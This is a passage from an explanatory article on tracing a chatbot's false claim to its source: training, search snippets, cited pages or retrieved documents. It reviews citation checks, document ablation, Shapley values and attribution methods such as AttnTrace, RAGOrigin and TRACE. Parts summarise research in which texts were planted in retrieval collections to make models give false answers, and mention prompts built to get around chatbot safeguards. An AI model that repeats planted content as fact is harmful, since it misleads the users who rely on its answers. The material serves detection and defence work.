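Kale also compared answers by how many searches the model had made. Claude Haiku was right 78% of the time after one search and 35% of the time after two. Kale interprets the general decline in accuracy as a sign that unnecessary retrieval can do harm. However, models choose when to search again, presumably more often on hard questions, which would produce the same pattern even if every search helped. Comparing searched with unsearched answers when search is on has the same flaw, which switching search off for every question avoids.

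The benefit of search also varies with the kind of question. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), turning search on raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32.2% to 81.9% on one section of the test and left it at about 53% on another. So a result from questions about a company's kettle recalls may not hold for questions about its share price.

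### When more than search changes

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. They measured agreement with PolitiFact by macro F1, which balances missed and mistaken uses of each rating and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the standard version, and the search version of GPT-4o mini scored 0.35 higher. Search was probably responsible for most of the gain, because 46% of GPT-4o Search's answers linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the rating. Other differences between the releases could account for some of it.

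Gemini had a true on/off setting for search, and its scores fell slightly with search on. But Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a link in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers. It may have rarely searched, or searched without returning its sources. DeVerna and colleagues blame poor retrieval, and it is hard to be more definite without a log of the searches. Most models improved greatly when they were given summaries of PolitiFact's articles directly. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so this mainly shows that the models could use the right answer when given it.

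A comparison between years is much harder to interpret. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the rate at which they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions they had previously declined and exposed them to unreliable sites.

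Search may well have contributed to the rise in false answers, but the models and their refusal policies changed at the same time, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* notes. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and gave false answers to 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every prompt with the same reliability, the false rate would have been 26%, so the end of refusals could account for roughly half of the rise from 18% to 35%. It would account for more if the refused prompts were harder than the rest, which they may have been. Correct debunkings also rose, from 51% to 65%.

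The Decoder gives figures for individual chatbots, and Perplexity's don't fit NewsGuard's explanation well. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated 47% of them a year later. It was already a search engine in 2024, so the arrival of search can't explain its decline.

The choice of month matters too. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts the false rate for 11 chatbots at 20%, so a comparison ending one month earlier would have shown hardly any increase. The rate in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) was a little over 28%. That audit used only ten false claims, so one widely copied story can move the average. Some of NewsGuard's prompts are also written to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and most people wouldn't use prompts like that.

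The audits are still useful for measuring how often chatbots repeat current falsehoods, and a company worried about its reputation may care about little else. But they can't show where the falsehoods came from. Neither can NPR's test, in which six chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories, because all six had internet access and NPR didn't repeat the questions with search off.

### Searches that never run, and searches that only confirm

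A chatbot with search turned on may still answer from memory. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture, which ChatGPT denied had happened. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes how the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the attack. This time it searched and answered correctly.

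The Tow Center attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search, not to an old training cutoff. This is probably right, although there was also more news to find by then. Anyone who knew only that the product had search would have taken the answer *Wired* got as a failure of search.

How often a model searches when search is on depends on the product. Kale asked four models 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs, and they searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of them. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's tests, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least nine in ten questions about recent news. Mistral Small searched on only one in five, though it was right 38 of the 39 times it did. If Mistral Small had repeated an old rumour, comparing its answers with search on and off might have shown almost no difference, because the two conditions were nearly the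 same. The tester should therefore also report the results for questions on which a search actually ran, bearing in mind that the model chose which questions to search on.

Luna searched every time Walters and colleagues let it, but in 53.6% of cases it answered from the result snippets without opening a page. When they gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same fixed search results, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. A false sentence in a snippet can therefore reach the answer even if the full page corrects it further down.

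Models also use search to confirm what they already believe. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, examined agents that answer difficult questions by searching repeatedly. With no tools and four attempts at each question, six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions from an existing test. The researchers then gave the models a search tool over a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the correct answers, and the average fell to 6.2%. The models had abandoned correct answers that they could give from memory, apparently because they couldn't find support for them or because misleading documents led them to other answers.

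When a claim appears only with search off, the search may have turned up a correction, or it may only have failed to turn up confirmation. In the second case, the claim could return with search on as soon as somebody publishes a page that repeats it.

The study also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. In more than half of the queries it came from the model's own reasoning, and in the rest it came from something the model had retrieved. When the agents did retrieve evidence for the right answer, they used it less than a third of the time. These were long investigations of obscure questions. A customer's question about kettles would normally need only a search or two, so the proportions may be quite different.

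An investigator can apply the same method to a single answer. Suppose a customer asks whether Tarnwick's kettles are safe, and the model's first query is "Tarnwick T2 recall March 2024 fire". The model hadn't retrieved anything yet, so if those details weren't in the conversation, the standing instructions or a saved note, they almost certainly came from the weights, even if the answer later cites a web page that contains all of them. If the first query is instead "Tarnwick kettle safety" and the recall appears only in the second query, after the results have come back, the web page is the more likely source.

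## Checking whether the cited pages contain the claim

If a claim seems to have come from the web, the investigator next has to find the page, starting with the answer's links, which anyone can check. The investigator should split the answer into single claims, open each cited page as it stood when the model answered, and mark each claim as stated, contradicted or absent. If a page contains the claim, the last step is to find the page's source for it.

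### Splitting the answer into claims

The sentence "Tarnwick recalled its T2 kettle in March 2024 after a kitchen fire" contains at least three claims: that there was a recall, that it happened in March 2024, and that a fire led to it. A link at the end may support only one of them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, argues that every key claim should link to its own evidence. Chatbots usually link less precisely. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) observed in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* that GPT-5, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen Chat typically put their links at the end of a sentence or paragraph.

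An answer may also report a claim without endorsing it. "Some posts claim that Tarnwick recalled the T2" is accurate if the posts exist, even if there was no recall. Vykopal and colleagues put such statements in a separate category because their checking software otherwise tended to treat them as factual claims that the evidence contradicted.

The most important claim in an answer may have no citation. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user asking how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, is in a coma. The answer had five citations, all attached to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none to the length of the coma, three months.

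### Opening the pages as they were

The investigator should read the copy of each page archived on the day of the answer, if there is one. If a link doesn't open, the page may have disappeared, or the model may have invented the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguished these cases by looking for old copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Across ten models and research agents, 5% to 18% of links didn't open. Rao and colleagues counted the 3% to 13% of all links that also had no archived copy as invented, though a few may have been real pages that the archive never saved. Trying a dead link in an ordinary browser is also worthwhile, because many sites block automated checks.

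The share of dead links that had once been real pages varied a lot between products. It was about two-thirds for OpenAI's research agent, while four of OpenAI's search models had no such links. A page that never existed can't have caused a claim, though the model may have read the claim somewhere else and given the wrong address.

An older test found far more bad links. In February 2025, the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages, and DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200. These rates can't be compared directly with those of Rao and colleagues, because identifying an article from an excerpt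 is a different task from citing a page for a fact.

In newer tests, the bigger problem seems to be cited pages that exist but don't support the answer. Journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) and found serious sourcing problems in a third of them. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of 1,609 of Google's AI Overviews. About 91% gave the correct answer, but the cited text supported only 67% of the individual claims. A claim's absence from the cited page is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false.

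Oumi, the AI company that ran the test, compared each claim with the passages Google's links pointed to and used its own model to judge whether they matched. Some of the claims judged unsupported may have been elsewhere on the same pages, so someone tracing a single claim should read the whole page.

### What each mark suggests

If the cited page states the claim, the model could have got it there, but only removing or altering the page can test whether it did. Still, an answer that repeats the page's misspelt street name probably drew on that page or a copy of it, while an answer that shares only the bare fact could have drawn on any source that states it.

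If the page contradicts the claim, the model may have misread it, seen an older version, or relied on its training instead. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, describes a case where Google was asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google answered that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's list of inductees, which included him.

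If the claim is absent from every cited page, there are three main possibilities:

- The claim came from the weights. The model should then be able to produce it with search off.
- It is a synthesis error. The investigator should look for two accurate pages that would produce the claim if someone combined them carelessly.
- It came from a page that the model read but didn't cite. The search log may list that page.

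Models visit pages without citing them often enough that a claim missing from the cited pages may still have come from retrieval. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), 30% of answers written in search mode had no citations, but only 15.6% involved no visit to a website. So in at least 14% of answers, the model visited a site and cited nothing. Logs may not list every visited page either, since GPT-4o's probably left some out. A claim's absence from the cited pages can also matter in court, as it did in a Munich judgment.

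Some of the pages cited for an answer may contain the claim while others don't. Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum and linked to three pages. The museum actually opened in May 1986. The first page, a Facebook post by Marley's daughter, had no opening date, and the second, a travel blog, was vague about the date. The third, a Wikipedia article, gave both 1986 and 1987. Only the Wikipedia article is a plausible source for the error, but Google's model may also have learned the wrong year in training, perhaps from an earlier copy of the same article.

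### Following the page back to its source

A page that contains the claim may have copied it. The Tow Center found that chatbots sometimes linked to copies of news articles on sites such as Yahoo News or AOL instead of the originals. If the page credits a source, the investigator should open that source and repeat the check. If it doesn't, a search for its most distinctive phrase may turn up earlier copies, which also help with the date test.

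A reputable page can cite an unreliable source. The journal article that cited the fake bixonimania research had passed peer review, so an investigator who checked only that article might have concluded that the disease was real. *From Fluent to Verifiable* describes a similar problem with Google Scholar, where AI-fabricated papers can enter later summaries and eventually get cited as established results.

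### Four assistants and 100 false claims

Vykopal and colleagues automated most of this procedure. They chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put each claim to four assistants through their ordinary web interfaces, with search on, and held 600 conversations with each assistant. In half of the conversations the user was a fact-checker who wanted to verify the claim, and in the other half the user was a believer who wanted it confirmed.

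The researchers rated the cited websites using Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news outlets, and lists of other known sites. A language model then split the answers into claims and compared each one with passages from the cited pages.

| Assistant | Rated sources that were credible | Rated sources that were not credible | Conversations citing a disinformation site | Claims the cited pages supported |
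|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 4% | 74% |

Only about one in 50 of GPT-5's rated sources was not credible, but because it cited an average of 20 sources each time, about one in seven of its conversations included a disinformation site. The share of conversations is more useful for tracing a single false claim. Qwen Chat rarely cited sources that were not credible, but when it did, they supported about 60% of the factual claims in the answer.

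The user's role made little difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% for fact-checkers and 2.7% for believers, and the margins of error overlap.

The last column of the table measures whether the cited pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a falsehood copied accurately from a propaganda site counts as supported. It may also miss some support, since the judging model was given only the five short passages most similar to each claim. If part of an answer had no link of its own, the researchers checked it against every page cited in the conversation, which is a reasonable way to look for support but doesn't show which page the assistant was citing for which claim.

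### Answers written from search snippets

A model may cite a page it never opened, as in the PayPal answer that Walters and colleagues got from GPT-5.6 Luna. An investigator who opened the cited article would find the claim in it, although Luna had received at most an extract.

A snippet may also come from an older copy of the page, so the page can contradict a claim that the snippet supports. Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations the same fixed search results. The cited page contradicted the answer 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, and 2.3% of the time when the model cited a page it had opened. They call such citations unfaithful, but they tested whether the page contradicted the answer, not whether it had caused the answer.

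A contradiction between the cited page and the answer was a strong sign that the answer was out of date. On open questions that included a request for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers and only 6 of 694 current ones. The outdated fact could have come from the weights or from an old snippet. The investigator can't tell which from the page alone and also needs the snippets, if the product or the API provides them.

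Models might skip the pages mainly on questions they would get wrong anyway, so the higher error rate doesn't prove that relying on snippets causes errors. The test on athletes' clubs suggests that it often does. Gemma-4-31b had opened no page in any of the 14 cases in which it endorsed an old club with search on, and when the researchers put the right page in the prompt, it endorsed none. The smaller qwen3-8b still endorsed an old club in 8 of 49 cases with the page in its prompt.

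### Citations added after the answer

Some systems look for citations only after writing the answer. Wallat and colleagues describe two such designs. In one, the model answers from its training, and the system then searches for pages that support the answer. In the other, the model reads retrieved documents before answering, but a second, separate search supplies the citations. In both designs, even accurate citations may not show where the answer came from.

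Other models write the citations along with the answer, so a citation can reflect what the model used. Wallat and colleagues tested one such model, Cohere's Command R+. They took short phrases from its answers, usually two to four tokens, added each phrase to a different document, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, they checked whether the model now cited the altered document. It did so 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had previously ignored it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

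The 55% is hard to interpret because the model might have cited those documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added the missing control in their 2026 follow-up by also running the question without the planted phrase. In those runs, the model always cited the documents it had cited for another sentence, so counting citations to them doesn't measure the phrase's effect. This objection doesn't apply to documents the model had previously ignored, but Khan and Bhuyan's rates for those were between 3% and 19% across four models and four sets of questions, far below 57%. The two studies used different models, different ways of choosing the phrase and different scoring, any of which could explain the gap.

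Neither experiment shows that the answers came from the weights. In Khan and Bhuyan's Joker example, the model may have read Heath Ledger's name in the article about him and then chosen a citation by matching words. They also point out that the altered document does contain the planted words, so a model told to cite the passages might just be following instructions.

Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than the model it was built from. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one.

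van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They found that its decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. By strengthening the parts of the model involved, they restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Citing and answering thus seem to be partly separate processes in this model, at least for one-sentence documents and simple questions.

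### One answer traced

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that Tarnwick, founded in 1998, recalled its T2 kettle in March 2024 after one caught fire in a kitchen, that a faulty thermostat was to blame, and that the recall covered 4,000 kettles. Tarnwick has the links, the search log and archived copies of the pages. (All the details are invented.)

| Claim | Linked page | Mark | What Tarnwick finds next | Likely source |
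|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick recalled the T2 in March 2024 | News article | Stated | The article credits a forum post from 10 May 2026 | The article, if removing it removes the claim |
| A T2 caught fire in a kitchen | Shop's review page | Absent now, but stated in the archived copy | A reviewer had copied the forum post, and the shop later deleted the review | The review |
| A faulty thermostat was to blame | Parts maker's recall notice | Absent | The notice doesn't mention Tarnwick, but another search result names the parts maker as its supplier | A synthesis error |
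| The recall covered 4,000 kettles | None | Absent | The log lists a blog with this figure, which the model opened but didn't cite | The uncited blog |
| Tarnwick was founded in 1998 | Tarnwick's website | Contradicted: the site gives 2008 | The snippet also gives 2008, and the model still answers 1998 with search off | The weights |

The news article and the review both go back to the same forum post, so they are not independent sources. If Tarnwick gets only the article corrected, the next search may still find the post.

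## Removing or altering the retrieved documents

To find out which page caused a false claim, an investigator who has the text the model received can remove or alter a page and measure how the answer changes. This method, called document ablation, can test pages one at a time or in chosen groups, unlike turning search off.

### Replaying the answer

The replay needs the whole prompt, including the instructions, the question and the exact passages the model received, in order. A company that runs its own chatbot can log all of this. Cui and Liu (*Needle-in-RAG*, 2026) also record where each passage starts and ends in the prompt, so they can later cut out a single phrase. An outsider's replay from archived pages is less exact, since the model may have seen only extracts. Search should be off during the replay so the model can't fetch another copy of a removed page.

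Counting how often the claim appears with and without the page takes many answers if the effect is small, because each answer either contains the claim or doesn't. If the model reports token probabilities, the tester can measure directly how likely it was to write the claim. Let $s$ be the words that state the claim, $C$ the context and $y_{<s}$ the part of the answer that comes before those words. The effect of document $d$ is the fall in log-probability when the tester removes it:

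$$D(d) = \log p_\theta(s \mid C,\, y_{<s}) - \log p_\theta(s \mid C \text{ without } d,\, y_{<s}).$$

With natural logarithms, a fall of 0 means the document made no difference, 0.7 means it roughly doubled the probability of the claim, and 2.3 means it multiplied the probability by ten.

This measure can mislead because it applies to one exact wording, so it also falls if the model would have made the same claim in other words. It can also mislead because the earlier part of the answer stays in place. If the answer begins "After a kitchen fire, Tarnwick recalled the T2", the first four words already make a recall likely, even without the page, so the tester should start measuring where the story first appears. Removing a page also shortens the prompt, and Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) suspect in *AttnTrace* that length alone affects these probabilities. Replacing the page with an unrelated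 one of similar length avoids that problem.

### When two pages repeat the claim

Suppose the model received three pages. A news article and a shop's review page both report the T2 recall, but Tarnwick's website doesn't mention it. The probabilities below are invented.

| Pages removed | Probability of the claim | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| Website | 0.90 | 0 |
| Article | 0.80 | 0.12 |
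| Review | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Article and review | 0.02 | 3.81 |

Removing the article and the review together cuts the probability from 90% to 2%. A tester who removed only one page at a time would miss this and conclude that no page mattered much.

The easiest solution is to find every page that repeats the claim and remove them all at once. A text search will find most of them but may miss a page that words the claim differently. Removing the pages together shows whether they mattered as a group, but not how much each one contributed.

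Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the effect between the pages. Imagine adding the pages to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each page raises the log-probability of the claim when it arrives. A page's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders. For $n$ pages,

$$\phi_d = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \big[\, v(B_\pi \cup \{d\}) - v(B_\pi) \,\big],$$

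where $\pi$ is an order, $B_\pi$ is the set of pages that come before $d$ in it, and $v$ is the log-probability of the claim given a set of pages.

In half of the orders, the article comes before the review and raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.85, a gain of 3.75 in log-probability. In the other half, it comes after the review and adds only 0.12. Its average gain is about 1.9. The review's is also about 1.9, and the website's is 0 if it makes no difference in any combination. These averages add up to the whole fall of 3.8. Although the article accounts for about half of that fall, the claim would still appear about 80% of the time if only the article were taken down.

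Computing exact Shapley values requires measuring every combination of pages. Three pages have eight combinations, but 20 pages have more than a million, so in practice people estimate the values from a random sample of combinations.

Giving the model each page alone is much quicker. This test catches copies, since each one is enough to produce the claim. It would miss a synthesis error like the one about Tarnwick's thermostat supplier, because the model needs both pages to produce that claim. Removing one page at a time catches that error but misses copies, because any remaining copy is still enough to produce the claim. A tester with little time could therefore run both quick tests.

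### Changing one detail

If the model also learned the claim in training, removing pages can't show whether it was copying from one of them. The tester can instead edit the article to date the recall to August 2023 rather than March 2024, then ask the question again. If the answer now gives August 2023, the date almost certainly came from the article, even if the weights contain the March version. The model may not have needed the article, though, since without it the model might have recalled March 2024 from training.

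If the answer still gives March 2024, the date may have come from the weights, another page or the question. The tester should then change the date everywhere it appears in the context, including headlines, snippets and web addresses. If the answer still gives March 2024 after that, the weights are the most likely source.

However, if a model learned the March date in training, changing the article to say August creates a new conflict. The model may then give the article less weight and answer from its training, hedge, or give both dates. So an answer that doesn't follow the edit is only weak evidence that the model wasn't using the original page. The test on athletes' clubs by Walters and colleagues showed that models also differ in how readily they follow a page.

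The new detail should be about as plausible as the old one. Testing several details helps, because a model may have learned the month of a recall in training but not the number of kettles. The tester can also change something harmless on the same page, such as the kettle's capacity, and ask about that. If the model's answer doesn't reflect this edit either, its failure to use the new date is only weak evidence of where the original date came from.

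### Removing sentences at random

Testing one page at a time is slow when there are dozens of pages, or when the tester wants to know which sentence was responsible. The method in *ContextCite* needs the context, the question, the answer and a model that can report the probability of a given text. It splits the context into sentences, removes about half of them at random, and records how likely the model still is to write the same statement. After repeating this many times, it fits a regression:

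$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

$v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed in and 0 if it was removed, $p(v)$ is the probability of the statement given the sentences that stayed in, and $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The regression is a lasso, which sets most of the scores to zero on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 rounds of random removal were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

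The tests ran two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one of news articles to summarise. With 32 removals, the method was at least as good as competing methods at finding the sentences whose removal most affected the answer. In separate tests with hidden instructions in the context, it ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each.

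A sentence can cause an answer without being false. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, into which the researchers had inserted text meant to trigger a refusal. *ContextCite* traced the refusal mainly to a different sentence, about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused when the inserted text wasn't there.

Random removal works fairly well when the context contains two copies of a claim, because both are missing in about a quarter of the runs. If five sentences repeat the claim, all five are missing in only one run in 32 on average. With 32 runs, there is more than a one in three chance that the regression has no data from a context without the claim.

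### Reading the model's attention

Wang and colleagues avoid most of this work by using attention weights, the numbers a model computes as it writes to set how much each earlier token feeds into the current one. Their method, AttnTrace, needs the retrieved texts, the question, the answer and a model whose internals are open. It draws a random 40% of the texts, runs the model over them together with the original answer, and scores each text by the five tokens in it that receive the most attention. It does this 30 times, averages the scores, and names the five highest-scoring texts. It uses random samples because attention spreads out when several texts support the same answer.

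In one set of tests, they planted five texts in a document collection to support a false answer, retrieved 50 texts for each question, and had each method name five suspects. The table gives the share of suspects that were planted, for two question sets, using Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each text in turn | 24% | 27% | 27–33 |
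| Giving the model each text alone | 87% | 77% | about 2 |
| Estimated Shapley values | 82% | 75% | 146–152 |
| ContextCite | 83% | 74% | 170–180 |
| AttnTrace | 96% | 95% | 8–9 |

Picking five texts at random would score about 10%, so removing one text at a time was not much better than guessing. Giving the model each text alone did well for a test that takes so little compute, but the conditions favored it because each planted text could produce the false answer by itself. In another experiment, the false answer required two planted texts together, and AttnTrace found 99% of the planted texts.

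For closed models such as GPT-5, Wang and colleagues had Llama read GPT-5's answers and used Llama's attention, instead of GPT-5's, to identify suspect texts. GPT-5 may have relied on different texts from the ones Llama attended to, which can be checked by removing the suspect texts and asking again. With three planted texts among those retrieved, GPT-5 gave the false answer to 42% of the questions. Removing the five suspect texts for each question lowered the rate to 4%, the same as before the planting.

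### Searching a whole document collection

Some chatbots answer from a company's own document collection. Removing the pages that misled the model once may not be enough there, because the next search may return others like them. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, designed a method called RAGOrigin for whoever runs the collection. It needs the documents, the retrieval system, the question and the wrong answer, but not the internals of the chatbot's model. It works in three steps:

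1. It ranks the documents by their similarity to the question. It then asks the chatbot the question with the first five documents, the next five and so on, until half of these batches have failed to reproduce the wrong answer.
2. It gives each document in those batches three scores: its similarity to the question according to the retrieval system, how well it helps a small open model predict the question, and how well it helps that model predict the wrong answer. It puts the scores on a common scale and averages them.
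3. It splits the documents into two groups by average score and blames the higher-scoring group.

The main tests used five sets of questions, collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and nine ways of planting false or disruptive texts. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin classified 97% to 100% of the documents correctly. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees. ContextCite classified 64% to 76% correctly on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy largely to its use of a single measure.

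Two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure how well a document matches the question, not whether it caused the answer. A close match is a good clue when someone wrote the document to be retrieved for that question, but an accurate page about the T2's safety would also match a question about whether the T2 is safe. All the tests used deliberately planted documents, so the method may do worse at finding an outdated page or a careless news article.

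It also relies on honest reports of wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could report a correct answer as wrong to get accurate documents deleted, and they recommend that a person check each case.

### Finding the words responsible

A page may have one false sentence among 50 accurate ones, so deleting the whole page can lose a lot of good information. Cui and Liu narrow the search to individual characters. Their method, RAGCharacter, requires the logged prompt, the wrong answer and the ability to query the model again. It first finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, masks just those words, and reruns the prompt. That first step is often enough, and it takes only one extra call to the model. If the error persists, the method masks up to five passages in turn, then up to five sentences in the most influential passage, then up to 12 phrases. Finally,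 it keeps halving the best phrase to find the shortest text whose removal stops the error. A full round takes a few dozen calls.

In their example, a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage correctly describes Sydney as the largest city but not the capital, and another falsely describes it as the capital. A text search for "Sydney" finds both, but only masking the false passage changes the answer.

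The tests of RAGCharacter covered two sets of questions, six models and five kinds of planted text. F1 measured the overlap between the text RAGCharacter found and the planted text, with 1 meaning an exact character-for-character match. The average F1 for each kind of planted text ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, a set of real search queries. GPT-5 mini declined to answer at least 88% of the time, so its results come from relatively few cases.

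The shortest text whose removal stops a false claim may itself be correct. For example, masking the correct model number "T2" might be enough to keep the recall out of an answer. Cui and Liu therefore record the text that states the wrong answer separately from the text whose removal prevents that answer.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that looks for suspicious tokens before the model answers. It requires the question, the retrieved documents and a model with open weights. For each token, it calculates how much a tiny change in the token's internal representation $x_i$ would affect the probability of a stock phrase $y$, "Yes, the answer is:".

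$$\text{influence}(x_i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P_\theta(y \mid x_{1:n}) \big\rVert_2.$$

It takes the most influential words from each document and keeps those that recur in several documents. It then repeats the calculation with each of these words in place of the stock phrase, and raises an alarm if the same influential words still recur.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on three sets of questions with small open models and five retrieved documents per question. At a balanced setting, it caught 88% of the cases with planted documents and raised false alarms on 13% of the clean ones. A more sensitive setting caught at least 95% of the cases with planted documents in tests with three of the models. It took about one second per question for two of those models and nine seconds for the third.

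TRACE detects agreement between documents, but accurate documents often agree too. Its false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. If five news sites carried a genuine safety notice about a kettle, TRACE might flag them. It would probably miss a single false article, because at the balanced setting a phrase has to recur in at least four documents.

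### When no document is responsible

If the claim came from the weights, these methods fail in different ways.

| Method | Likely result when the weights supplied the claim |
|---|---|
| Removal, Shapley values and ContextCite | Every document's effect is close to zero |
| AttnTrace | It names five texts anyway |
| RAGOrigin | It blames one group of documents anyway |
| RAGCharacter | It doesn't start unless a passage contains the wrong answer |
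| TRACE | It raises no alarm unless the documents happen to agree |

AttnTrace always flags some texts as suspect because it ranks them against each other. RAGOrigin's first step may also take a long time, since even irrelevant batches would reproduce the wrong answer. RAGCharacter would miss the thermostat error too, because neither page contains the wrong answer.

A result close to zero doesn't prove that the claim came from the weights. The claim may instead have come from the customer's question, a saved note or the standing instructions. The tester can remove or reword these too.

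Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model the question without any documents before looking for one that caused the error. If the model gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. They tested this check on 100 wrong answers from each of their question sets, all given with no planted documents, and it correctly attributed 97% of them to the model. But that test couldn't measure how often the check would wrongly rule out a planted document. If Tarnwick's false recall were both in the weights and on a retrieved page, the model would repeat it without documents, and the check would rule out the page. Changing the date on the page might still reveal that the model had been copying from it.

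## Reading the source from the model's internal state

If the false T2 recall appears both in the weights and on a retrieved page, the answer looks the same whichever source the model used. Yu and colleagues call this the attribution blind spot. Removing the page doesn't show which source the model used, and altering it creates a conflict with the weights that didn't exist when the customer asked.

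Someone who has the model's weights can examine its computation as well as its text. A model processes its input in layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's hidden state. If using retrieved text and recalling training data leave different patterns in these numbers, a classifier might learn to tell them apart. The tester needs access to the internals of the same model that gave the answer.

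### When stored and retrieved facts meet

Models move information from one token to another through components called attention heads. In *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked named entities through the layers of models that had both a stored and a retrieved fact available. Different sets of heads carried the two kinds of fact. When the facts conflicted, traces of both persisted from layer to layer. The signal built up if they agreed, and the amount of build-up determined how much it influenced the answer.

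If this is right, when a rumour is both in the model's weights and on a retrieved page, both sources contribute to the answer. Even someone who can see the whole computation may then be unable to attribute the claim to just one of them.

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025) also distinguishes in-context heads from parametric heads, but *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found less separation, with highly influential heads contributing to memory and context at once. Both findings could hold if most heads specialise and a few important ones don't. Either way, an investigator can't determine the source of a claim just by checking which heads were active.

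When retrieved text contradicts a model's memory, which one the model follows seems to depend on how confident it is in the remembered fact. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) summarises earlier work showing that models rely on memory for facts they are confident about and on the context for less familiar ones. A false page about a small kettle maker would therefore probably override the model's memory more easily than a false page about the capital of France. The same study trained models on controlled data, and they resolved conflicts robustly only if the data had certain features, including some inconsistency within documents. This behaviour may therefore vary between models.

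A model sometimes states both the retrieved fact and the one it learned in training, so an investigator can see what each source contains without looking inside the model. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a year, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered value, stated the original one too, and objected that the source seemed wrong. Smaller models in the same family almost never did this.

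### Training a probe on single-source prompts

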